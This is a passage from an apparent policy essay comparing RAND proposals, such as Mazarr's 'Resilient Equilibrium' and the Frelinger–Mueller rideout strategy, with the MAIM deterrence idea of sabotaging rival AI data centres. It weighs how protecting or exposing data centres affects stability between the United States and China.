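In more recent work, RAND looks for ways to achieve stability without threatening sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the warning from RAND's first reply that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts that the United States or China could carry out the top step of the escalation ladder, since neither could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Stopping a project concentrated in a few data centres would take far fewer strikes, though a state that expected them could spread its computers out.

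Mazarr's main disagreement with MAIM is about how quickly superintelligence will arrive. If it arrives through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, no single moment will give one country complete control. The bigger danger is then a growing series of separate harms, such as AI-assisted terrorism and accidents, which bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent.

Mazarr therefore proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would invest in intelligence about foreign AI and keep its own industry competitive. Above all, it would prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents, and would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not count for much while the two governments trust each other so little.

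Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar position. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. For AI, this means making the American AI industry hard to knock out and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win or slow the race. The countermeasures would presumably include jammers, microwave weapons and patterns that confuse enemy software.

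These proposals reverse the advice that follows from MAIM. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, with less than the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch and sabotage them without killing many people. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want data centres well protected. Protection makes a surprise attack less tempting if progress is gradual and neither side can gain complete control. If a recursion could give one country permanent dominance within months, a well-protected data centre would frighten rivals more than an exposed one and give them a reason to strike before the protection was finished.
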